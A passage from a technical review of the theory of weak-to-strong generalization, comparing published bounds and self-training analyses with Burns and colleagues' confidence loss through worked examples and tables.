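where both distances are root-mean-square averages. To find the posterior mean teacher, take a finished student, consider every supervisor that could have led to it, and average their predictions in proportion to how likely each one is. Suppose the true answer is 1, and that a supervisor predicting 0.5 and one predicting 0.9 are equally likely to have produced a student that predicts 0.7. The posterior mean teacher then also predicts 0.7, so the residual is zero. The supervisors' average squared error is 0.13, the misfit is 0.04 and the student's error is 0.09.

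In this example the student beats its average supervisor but not the better of the two, whose error is 0.01. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee a gain in every pairing of student and supervisor.

The proof splits the average distance from the truth to the possible supervisors into the distance from the truth to their mean, plus the supervisors' spread around that mean. It likewise splits the average distance from the student to the supervisors into the distance from the student to their mean, plus the same spread. Subtracting one from the other cancels the spread and leaves an exact expression for the gain, which includes the product of (mean supervisor minus student) and (truth minus student). Xu and colleagues replace this product with its largest possible size, which gives ε.

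This last step matters for the confidence loss because it discards the direction the student moved. Suppose the confidence term moves the student in the example from 0.70 to 0.85.

| True answer | Student's prediction | Misfit | Residual | Bound on the student's error | Student's actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.040 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.063 | 0.045 | 0.113 | 0.023 |
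| 0 | 0.70 | 0.040 | 0 | 0.490 | 0.490 |
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.063 | 0.255 | 0.723 | 0.723 |

The residual rises faster than the misfit in both cases, so the guarantee weakens even when the student improves. For squared loss, a student at distance D from its posterior mean teacher adds D² to the misfit and 2D times the student's typical error to the residual. The increase in misfit is larger only if the student is more than twice as far from the mean teacher as from the truth. The confidence loss can produce such a student, but only if the student's answers are mostly right.

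The same thing happens with cross-entropy. For this loss, the distance from the posterior mean teacher is measured between log-probabilities, and the theorem's misfit is the KL divergence with the student's prediction first. Suppose every supervisor that could have produced the student gives "yes" 0.10, and the student gives it 0.775. The misfit is 1.28, and the residual is 0.79 if "yes" is right and 2.71 if it is wrong. Over many such questions, the theorem guarantees a gain only if the student is right in more than about 85% of them, far above the exact break-even point of 40%. The proof drops the direction of the product in its last step. Keeping it again gives the exact gains, 2.05 if "yes" is right and −1.39 if it is wrong.

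The theorem's ideal case, where the residual is zero, also describes a different kind of gain from the one the confidence loss is meant to produce. There, the student equals its posterior mean teacher, and its gain is exactly the spread of the possible supervisors. It has averaged out mistakes that differ between supervisors but kept any that they all share. A student that corrects a shared mistake has to move away from the mean teacher, which increases the residual.

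Shared mistakes seem to matter more in practice. On Amazon product reviews, Xu and colleagues trained students on the averaged predictions of several supervisors, which stand in for the posterior mean teacher. The students' loss fell, mainly because the variance fell. But the bias, which averaging over supervisors doesn't remove, was much larger than the variance.

The proof that the residual vanishes covers only a regression example. The student has a very wide, fixed random layer and trains its output layer on weak labels with a ridge penalty. There are fewer weak labels than the supervisor has dimensions, so the student can't recover the whole supervisor. As the student grows, the misfit approaches B(1 − m), where B is the variance of each of the supervisor's weights and m is the number of weak labels per dimension. With half as many labels as dimensions, the student's gain approaches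 half of B. The student trains on weak labels alone, so the example doesn't extend to the confidence loss.

### Is confidence itself an advantage?

Xu and colleagues also derive a result that mentions the confidence loss by name. The misfit in their KL inequality equals the reverse cross-entropy between student and supervisor, minus the entropy of the student's prediction. Substituting this gives

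student's cross-entropy ≤ supervisor's cross-entropy − reverse cross-entropy + student's entropy + ε

The student's entropy appears with a plus sign, so Xu and colleagues conclude that lower-entropy, more confident predictions favour weak-to-strong gains. They present the confidence loss as consistent with this, since it pushes predictions towards 0 or 1. In their summary for general readers on the conference website, they write that larger and more confident students are more likely to show these gains.

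The algebra is correct, but the conclusion assumes the student's entropy can fall while everything else stays the same. The reverse cross-entropy and the residual depend on the same predictions as the entropy. The next table uses the exact gain formula for a weak label that assigns probability 0.10 to the student's answer.

| Student's confidence in its answer | Entropy | Gain if right | Gain if wrong | Share of right answers needed |
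|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.69 | 1.70 | −0.69 | 29% |
| 0.775 | 0.53 | 2.05 | −1.39 | 40% |
| 0.95 | 0.20 | 2.25 | −2.89 | 56% |

Raising the student's confidence from 0.775 to 0.95 adds 0.20 to the gain on a right answer and 1.50 to the loss on a wrong one. Over the whole table, entropy falls by 0.49, but the residual for a wrong answer rises from 1.43 to 4.92. The best confidence for a group of similar answers is the share of them that are right, so extra confidence helps an underconfident student and hurts an overconfident one.

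A student can also become more confident by agreeing more strongly with its supervisor. If the right answer is "yes" and the weak label gives "yes" a probability of 0.10, a student that moves from 0.10 to 0.025 lowers its entropy from 0.33 to 0.12, but its cross-entropy against the right answer rises by 1.39.

Reverse cross-entropy, which Xu and colleagues recommend as a training loss, can make a student confident in its supervisor's answers. For a fixed weak label, the loss is linear in the student's prediction, so its lowest point is at 0 or 1. A label of 0.6 pulls the student all the way to 1, as does a label of 0.95, only more strongly. A flexible student trained on this loss alone for long enough would have almost no entropy in its predictions and would repeat every answer of its supervisor. The confidence loss also lowers entropy, but it pushes the student towards its own answers instead.

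Xu and colleagues use this property of reverse cross-entropy for a different purpose. They prove that, in yes/no tasks, moving all the labels towards 0.5 doesn't change which student has the lowest loss. In their experiments, students trained with reverse cross-entropy stayed accurate even when the labels were almost indistinguishable from 0.5, while students trained with ordinary cross-entropy quickly got worse. This supports using reverse cross-entropy with an uncertain supervisor, but it has little to do with a student overruling a confident one.

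The weaker results of the simpler confidence terms that Burns and colleagues tried are also evidence against entropy as the explanation.

### What a bound on the finished student leaves out

Li and Cai constructed cases that can't be distinguished using unlabelled data, which shows that such data can't determine whether a student's disagreements with its supervisor help. For the linear students they study, the gain splits into a part that can be computed from the models' predictions and one average that depends on the true answers. In the worst case, any method that uses unlabelled data to guess whether the student has beaten its supervisor is wrong at least half of the time.

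For yes/no questions, a modest number of true labels would be enough to check a particular student. With the true answers to 100 randomly chosen disagreements, the estimated share in which the student is right has a standard error of at most 5 percentage points, which is usually enough to distinguish a share of 55% from the break-even point of 40%. But this check applies only to a student that has already been trained.

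These bounds don't include the confidence weight, the warm-up or the batch threshold. Two students that make the same predictions have the same exact gain and the same limits on their error, even if one learned those predictions with the confidence loss and the other had them from pretraining. The bounds take as inputs the share of disagreements in which the student is right, the student's robustness and its distance from the mean teacher, so they can't explain why the loss raised PGR so much for the largest students, or why it hurt Qwen-14B on BoolQ. Xu and colleagues write that a fuller account will probably require understanding how pretraining shapes a model's representations. For the confidence loss, it would also have to track how the student's own answers change from the end of the warm-up to the end of training.

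## Which theories include the student's own predictions?

Theories of self-training describe a model that learns from its own answers, and several proofs give conditions under which this makes the model more accurate. None of these proofs covers the confidence loss, because each omits some parts of the loss. Burns and colleagues keep the weak label in the target throughout, recompute the student's hardened answer at every step, increase that answer's weight during the warm-up, and use a threshold to split each batch in half. But the proofs show how a student's own answers can become better training labels than the ones it started with, and when they become worse.

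### One extra round on hardened answers

The simplest case has two separate rounds of training. In *Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels Provably Increases Model Accuracy*, Das, Dhillon and colleagues (2025) train a classifier on noisy labels, have it relabel the same examples with hard labels, and train again on those new labels alone.

Their examples belong to two classes, +1 and −1. One direction in the feature space separates the classes with a gap between them, and the features vary at random in all other directions. Chance reverses each label with probability p, independently of the example. Both classifiers use a simple average as their weights and answer with the sign of weights times features:

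first weights = average of (noisy label × features)

second weights = average of (first classifier's answer × features)

Suppose 40% of the labels are flipped at random. Along the separating direction, 60% of the examples push the average the right way and 40% the wrong way, so only 20% of the signal remains. The random variation in the other directions is as large as it would be with clean labels. Even so, the first classifier may classify most training examples correctly, especially those far from the boundary. If it gets 95% of them right, about 90% of the signal remains in the second average.

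The danger is that the first classifier's random errors influenced its answers on every training example, so the second round can reinforce them. This dependence makes the proof difficult. Das and colleagues show that the second round still helps if three conditions hold:

- p is close to one half.
- The number of examples lies between roughly d/(1 − 2p)², times a logarithm, and d²/(1 − 2p)², where d is the number of features.
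- The features vary by similar amounts in all the directions that don't separate the classes.

With too few examples, the first classifier's answers are no more accurate than the labels, so relabelling can't help. Das and colleagues think the upper limit may only reflect their method of proof.

Retraining helps because label noise weakens the second classifier's error bound less than the first's. If each label is flipped with probability p, the first classifier's error shrinks exponentially with a quantity proportional to (1 − 2p)², while the dominant term in the second classifier's bound has 1 − 2p instead. At p = 0.45, these factors are 0.01 and 0.1. The gain also grows with the separation between the classes. In a simulation with well-separated classes, retraining raised test accuracy from 89% to 97.67%. With the same noise and number of examples but classes close together, it gave no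 improvement.

The procedure resembles the confidence loss with the student's answers frozen at the end of the warm-up and α then set to 1. The important difference is the kind of error, because a weak supervisor may get every question of a certain type wrong. The first classifier would then learn the wrong answer for that type, and the second round would train on it as if it were correct. The theorem therefore fits Burns and colleagues' experiment with randomly flipped labels much better than it fits training with a real weak supervisor.

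Das and colleagues also tested a variant, for which they had no theorem, that retrains only on examples where the first model's answer matches the given label. They used it on image data whose labels they had deliberately corrupted to protect privacy. In the noisiest setting on CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes, 33% of the given labels were correct, as were 59% of the model's answers and 76% of the answers that matched the given labels. Test accuracy rose from 57.8% to 60.1% with full retraining and to 63.8% with retraining on only the matching examples.

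The confidence loss treats disagreements less drastically. With a hard weak label, a disagreement gives a neutral target at α = 0.5 and a target that favors the student's answer at α = 0.75. The CIFAR-10 result suggests that when labels are very noisy, setting disagreements aside may be better than training toward the student's answer, but the noise in that experiment was random.

### Relabelling at every step

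The confidence loss relabels examples continuously rather than in separate rounds, because the student's hardened answer changes as the student does. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2020) analyse this kind of relabelling in *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift*. Their student is a linear classifier that already does fairly well. At each gradient step, they label every example with the classifier's current answer, treat that label as fixed and update the weights. They prove that this takes the same path as minimising exp(−|z|), a stand-in for the entropy of the prediction, where z is the student's logit.

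The slope of Chen and colleagues' function is closer to that of the hardened term in the confidence loss than to that of true entropy. At z = 0.2, a probability of 0.55, their function pushes the prediction away from 0.5 with a strength of 0.82, compared with 0.45 for the hardened term and 0.05 for entropy. For confident answers, their function and the hardened term nearly coincide.

The setting also has systematic errors. Each input has a signal that determines the true answer and a spurious feature that was correlated with the answer in the original training data but is independent of it in the new, unlabelled data. The starting classifier uses both, and the objective doesn't specify which to drop.

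Self-training can still drop the spurious feature. To see why, suppose this feature adds 1 to the logit for half of the examples and subtracts 1 for the other half.

- If the signal alone gives a logit of 3, the average loss is 0.077 with the spurious feature and 0.050 without it.
- If the signal gives a logit of 0, the average loss is 0.368 with the spurious feature and 1 without it.

Training on confident examples therefore reduces the spurious feature's weight, and training on examples where the signal is inconclusive increases it. The outcome depends on which effect is larger over the whole dataset.

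Chen and colleagues' main theorem gives conditions under which the confident examples outweigh the undecided ones. The signal must form well-separated clusters, each with a single peak and a smooth spread, so that there are examples at many levels of confidence. Without that spread, the student may already be so sure of most examples that they have almost no gradient, and a few undecided ones can pull it the wrong way. The starting classifier must also put enough weight on the signal and only a little on the spurious feature. Its weight on the spurious feature then falls below any chosen ε in a number of steps proportional to ln(1/ε). With a finite dataset, the required number of unlabelled examples grows as 1/ε⁴, so halving ε takes 16 times as many.

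They prove that a sufficiently accurate starting classifier becomes the best possible one in a simpler case, where the signal is a single number with a normal distribution in each class.

In their experiments, self-training sometimes raised accuracy and sometimes lowered it. They coloured images of handwritten digits so that the colour usually matched the digit in the training data but not in the new data. When colour matched the digit in 95% of training images, self-training raised accuracy on the new data from 82% to 91%. At 97%, the starting classifier was only 72% accurate, and self-training lowered this to 67%. On photographs of faces where hair colour predicted gender in training, self-training raised accuracy from 81% to 88%. In that experiment, the self-training objective also included the loss on the original, correctly labelled data.

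This is the closest theory to the student's half of the confidence loss. It has hardened answers, one continuous run and systematic errors, and its student must be good enough when self-training begins, as the confidence loss's student must be after the warm-up. But the analysed objective contains no weak labels and has a fixed threshold of 0.5. Training also rescales the weights to the same length after each step, so the student can't lower its loss just by making all its logits larger.

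The missing weak labels change where training ends. The following calculation isn't in their paper. Consider a linear student trained with the confidence loss that has stopped using the spurious feature, which we assume averages zero. Its probability p and hardened answer h now depend only on the signal, so the student's own term doesn't push it to start using the feature again. The weak labels do, if the supervisor relies on that feature:

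slope on the spurious weight = −(1 − α) × average of (weak label × spurious feature)

When the student ignores the feature, the push to use it is zero only if the weak labels are uncorrelated with the feature. So if the supervisor uses the feature, ignoring it is not a stationary point for any α below 1. At α = 0.75, the push is a quarter as strong as under plain imitation. If the student's early answers were accurate enough, the loss term for its own predictions should oppose this push, and the student would end up using the feature less than under plain imitation, but not ignoring it.

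Liu and colleagues' Waterbirds results are consistent with this. The confidence loss helped the worst group far more when the supervisor had learned from images with misleading backgrounds and the student's images had balanced ones than in the reverse case. The first case matches Chen and colleagues' setting. This evidence is limited because the two cases differed in both the supervisor and the student's data.

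### Making similar questions agree

Another way to use the student's predictions is to compare them with each other. *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2020) studies a student that fits an earlier model's labels while keeping its answer the same when an input changes slightly. The student minimises a weighted sum of the share of inputs on which it disagrees with the labels and the share on which some small change would flip its answer.

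They use an expansion condition like the one that Lang and colleagues later adapted to weak-to-strong training. An expansion factor of c means that any small enough group of inputs from one class has a neighbourhood at least c times as large. The theorem needs a factor above 3, and the earlier model must mislabel less than a third of every class. If no small change to an input ever changes its true answer, then

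student's error ≤ 2/(c − 1) × earlier model's error

Here c is the smaller of the expansion factor and 1/m, where m is the largest share of any class that the earlier model mislabels. The mistakes can follow any pattern that meets these conditions.

The proof is a counting argument. Suppose the true answer is "yes" for 100 inputs, the earlier model mislabels 20 of them, and c is 5. Suppose also that a student that is fully consistent across neighbours repeats 10 of the 20 mistakes.

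1. By expansion, the neighbourhood of those 10 inputs contains at least 50 "yes" inputs.
2. At most 20 of the 50 are mislabelled, so at least 30 have correct labels.
3. The student gives neighbours the same answer, so it is wrong on those 30 and contradicts their labels.
4. It also contradicts the labels of the 10 mistakes it corrected, which makes at least 40 contradictions.

A student that answers everything correctly contradicts only the 20 wrong labels, so it has a lower loss. By the same count, the best student repeats at most 5 of those labels and gets at most 5 correctly labelled inputs wrong. Its error is at most 10%, half the error of the model that labelled the data.

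Wei and colleagues' theorem covers deep networks, whereas few of the weak-to-strong theorems go beyond frozen features or very small networks. It gives the number of unlabelled examples a network needs if it can separate the classes with a wide margin. The result doesn't extend to the confidence loss, which compares each prediction only with a hardened copy of itself. The theorem's objective also requires consistent predictions on neighbouring inputs, such as paraphrases. A network that shares its weights across inputs may make consistent predictions without this requirement, but if it were removed from the objective, the student with the lowest loss would be a copy of the earlier model.

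The error limit also excludes some supervisors in later experiments. GPT-2 mislabelled about 35% of the questions in two of the three datasets on which it supervised Qwen-14B, so it must have mislabelled more than a third of at least one class. In the example Wei and colleagues use to verify their condition, which has normally distributed clusters, at most 16% of each class can be mislabelled.

Another theorem by Wei and colleagues contains the only close counterpart to the batch threshold in these analyses. Its student has no labels and minimises only its inconsistency. The student could do this by always answering "yes", so the theorem requires every predicted class to make up a minimum share of the inputs. If the expansion factor is above 1 and the classes are well separated, the student then recovers the true classes, though it may swap "yes" and "no".

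The batch threshold prevents the same collapse by making half of the hardened answers in each batch "yes". This fixes the share exactly in every batch, while the theorem only needs a minimum share over the whole distribution. The theorem also supports Burns and colleagues' argument about the supervisor's role. If the student already separates the classes, labels with many errors might be enough to identify which class is which.

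### Too many rounds

Self-training can remove real knowledge along with the noise. *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* (Wu, Yang and Sun, 2026) studies this in repeated rounds of linear regression with more features than examples. The first model is trained on noisy labels. Each later model has the smallest weights that fit the previous model's predictions on fresh inputs.

Each round keeps only the part of the previous weights that the fresh inputs can reveal. Noise spreads over all directions, so every round removes some of it. Most of the signal survives if it lies in a direction where the inputs vary a lot, but each round also permanently removes a little of it.

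Wu and colleagues give exact formulas for the limit of very large problems. Let s be the variance of the inputs along the signal direction (it is 1 in all others), τ the number of features per example minus one, r² the size of the signal and σ² the variance of the label noise. After t rounds of self-training, the error from lost signal is

r²s · [1 − (s/(s + τ))^(t+1)]²

The random error starts at σ²/τ plus a small term. Each round divides it by 1 + τ and adds a smaller amount of new error. The table uses these formulas with s = 25 and the other three quantities equal to 1.

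| Rounds of self-training | Error from lost signal | Random error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 1.07 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.18 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 0.12 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 1.10 | 0.08 | 1.18 |

Two rounds are best here, and after five the model is worse than before any self-training. If the rounds continued forever, it would predict zero for everything. Wu and colleagues also give a way to choose the number of rounds from the data.

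The confidence loss probably doesn't cause this kind of forgetting. The same student keeps training from its current weights, while Wu and colleagues' procedure trains a new model from scratch in each round. The weak labels also keep a weight of at least 0.25 in the target, so the student never learns only from its own predictions.

The benefit doesn't transfer directly either, because in this regression model it depends on fresh inputs. A second model trained on the same inputs as the first would reproduce the first. The student in Burns and colleagues' language experiments sees every input twice, and the loss term based on its own predictions can affect it only because hardening, a step the regression model lacks, turns a prediction such as 0.7 into a 1.

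### Mixing weak labels with the original model's answers

The theories so far use either the student's own answers or an earlier model's labels as the target. Somerstep and colleagues combine weak labels with the strong model's original behaviour. They treat a pretrained model as a mixture of hidden concepts, such as personas, each with its own way of answering. Fine-tuning is meant to make the model always use one concept, such as the pirate persona from their experiments. The supervisor uses the right concept but answers inaccurately.

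In one theory, weak training is regression on the weak labels with a penalty for moving away from the original model. The trained student is a compromise between the supervisor and the original model, and a proposition gives a lower limit on its error that combines the biases of both.

To illustrate the problem with a simplified example of our own, suppose the right concept is the weights (1, 0) and a wrong one is (0, 1). The original model uses each concept half of the time, so its average is (0.5, 0.5). The table gives the student's squared distance from (1, 0) when it ends up at a weighted average of the original model and a supervisor.

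| Share of the original model | Supervisor at (0.6, 0) | Supervisor at (0.2, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| 0.75 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Keeping part of the original model helps only with the worse supervisor, and no share reaches the target.

Somerstep and colleagues say the confidence loss can be seen as strengthening the pull towards the original model. This would explain why the model trained with their stand-in for the loss, which used both models' answers, kept the facts right but lost the pirate style. They also say the loss weakens the supervisor's influence when the supervisor is unsure. It does so only indirectly, since the weight α is the same for every example, but a student can more easily keep its own answer when the supervisor's label is near 0.5.

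In a later paper, Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, extend the framework to a broader class of mixtures and write out a combined objective:

squared error on weak labels + λ × squared error on the original strong model's answers

With equally many examples of each kind and enough data, this is the same as training on a mixed target that gives the original model's answer a weight of λ/(1 + λ), so λ = 3 corresponds to α = 0.75. They prove that the student doesn't converge to the right answers, however much data it trains on, because both parts of the target are biased. Of these results, this is the closest to a theorem about the confidence loss's mixed target.

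They also prove a negative result for label refinement, the method they used in the pirate experiment. It trains the student only on answers that the strong model writes with weak examples in its prompt. The 2024 paper showed that the error from choosing the wrong concept shrinks exponentially with the number of examples in the prompt. If the supervisor's overlap with the right concept is 0.6 and the noise variance is 1, one of its formulas gives a factor of exp(−0.01n) for n examples, which is 0.37 for 100 examples and 0.007 for 500. The 2025 paper emphasises that with any fixed set of examples, the strong model still gives some weight to wrong concepts, so its answers remain biased.

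Somerstep and colleagues describe a procedure that converges to the right answer. It estimates the concepts from the strong model's outputs and uses the weak labels to estimate how often the target task uses each concept. It then matches the two sets of estimates and recombines them. They call the procedure idealised and possibly impractical for real tasks such as mathematical reasoning. In a small persona experiment, they approximated it by sorting the strong model's outputs into clusters and training on the cluster closest to the weak answers. The student learned the persona without losing accuracy.

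These negative results apply only partly to the confidence loss. In both papers, the original model's answers stay fixed, so a student that relies on them keeps the faults it had before fine-tuning. With the confidence loss, the student learns from the weak labels during the warm-up and then trains on its current answers.

Hardening can also take the target outside the range between the two biased sources. Suppose the correct answer to a question is "yes", the weak label gives it 0.4, and the student gives it 0.6 after the warm-up. Every average of 0.4 and 0.6 is at most 0.6, but the hardened target at α = 0.75 is 0.85. If the student gave it only 0.45, the hardened target would be 0.10, which would increase the error. Somerstep and colleagues point out that the continuous outputs in their model generally lack the separation between classes that self-training needs. Their results are therefore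 probably a better guide to writing style and other open-ended text than to yes/no questions.

### Confidence as a filter

A training method can use the student's confidence to choose examples without changing their labels. After ordinary weak-to-strong training, Liu and colleagues retrain the student on the examples where it is most confident, still using the weak labels as targets. Their two theorems don't cover this retraining. They concern a supervisor trained on true labels and a student that only imitates it, where both are linear models on frozen features.

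The theorems explain why the choice of examples matters. Call examples with an unexpected background the minority. Write ℓ for their share in the supervisor's training data, u for their share in the student's and v for their share in the test data. Let S be the separation between typical and untypical backgrounds, and k, which is at least 2, the number of dimensions linked to the background in the supervisor's features. When the student represents backgrounds in an unrelated way and has plenty of weak labels, the errors simplify to

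supervisor's error ∝ k + (v − ℓ)² · S

student's error ∝ 1 + (u − ℓ)² · S

With k = 2, S = 20, ℓ = 0.4 and v = 0.5, the supervisor's error is 2.2. If u is also 0.4, the student's error is 1. If u is 0.1, the student's error is 2.8, which is higher than the supervisor's, and adding more weak labels doesn't reduce it. An imitating student therefore does best when its data has the same mix of backgrounds as the supervisor's, even if that mix is unbalanced.

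When the supervisor learned from misleading backgrounds and the student's data was balanced, the student's most confident examples included fewer from the minority group. Selecting them moved u closer to ℓ, in line with the theorem's recommendation. The filter helps here by bringing the student's data closer to what the supervisor can label well. This explanation doesn't depend on trusting the student's own answers.

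The retraining loss does depend on the student's predictions in another way. If p is the student's probability for the weak label, the loss is (1 − p^g)/g, where g is between 0 and 1. Its slope is the cross-entropy slope multiplied by p^g, so a label that the student finds unlikely has less influence. With g = 0.7 and a student that gives a hard weak label a probability of 0.05, the pull towards the label is 0.12, compared with 0.95 under plain imitation and 0.20 under the confidence loss with α = 0.75. But the retraining loss always pulls towards the weak label, while the confidence loss stops pulling once the student reaches the mixed target, which at α = 0.75 still favours the student's own answer.

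### How the assumptions compare

The table compares the conditions of each analysis with those of the original experiments.

| Work | Role of the student's own predictions | Schedule | Errors in the labels | Starting point | Weight on own predictions | Class balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues, the actual loss | Hardened answers in a target mixed with weak labels | One run, new target at every step | Systematic errors of a weaker model | Pretrained, with a new final layer | Rises to 0.5 or 0.75 | Half of each batch "yes" |
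| Das and colleagues | Hardened answers replace the labels | Two rounds | Random flips | No pretraining | 0, then 1 | Not enforced |
| Chen and colleagues | Hardened answers are the only labels | One run, new labels at every step | Systematic errors from a spurious feature | Already trained classifier | 1 | Equal classes assumed, not enforced |
| Wei and colleagues | Must agree between similar inputs | Fixed labels, outcome at the minimum | Any pattern, under a third of each class | Doesn't matter | Fixed weight on consistency | Minimum class size, only in the version without labels |
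| Wu and colleagues | Unhardened predictions replace the labels | Many rounds on fresh inputs | Random noise in the first round | New model each round | 0, then 1 | None (regression) |
| Somerstep and colleagues, 2025, weak training | Original model's outputs mixed with weak labels | One fit to fixed targets | Systematic errors of a weaker model | Pretrained mixture of concepts | Fixed | None |
| Liu and colleagues, retraining without a theorem | Choose examples and reduce the pull of unlikely labels | Second round | Weaker model's errors, including spurious features | Pretrained features, frozen | No own answers in the target | Not enforced |

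Only the actual loss combines a mixed target with hardened answers that change during training. A proof would need to account for both, because the weak labels alter where Chen and colleagues' student settles, and the 2025 Somerstep paper relies on a fixed target, which the changing answers rule out. No analysis includes a weight on the student's own predictions that grows during a run, although it jumps from 0 to 1 between rounds in two of them. This gap matters because the gradual increase, or warm-up, determines which answers the student starts to reinforce.

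A search of research preprints on 6 December 2026, using three queries, found no theorem about the confidence loss or about cross-entropy against a mix of the weak label and the student's own prediction. Among the nearest matches, Yao and colleagues only test the loss, and Oh and colleagues leave its analysis to future work. Das and colleagues list the bootstrapping method of Reed and colleagues, a close predecessor of the confidence loss, as lacking rigorous theory.

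The search did not cover self-distillation, in which a model learns from the soft predictions of an earlier copy of itself, and a closer result may exist there. Das and colleagues describe a 2019 analysis by Dong and others in which the soft labels change during training, whereas most of the other proofs keep the targets fixed. The analysis gives conditions, which Das and colleagues call complicated, under which the model learns the correct answers despite noisy labels. But soft labels that matched the student's predictions at every step would add nothing to the gradient of the confidence loss, so the result's relevance depends on how often the labels change and whether the argument still holds when soft labels are converted to hard ones.
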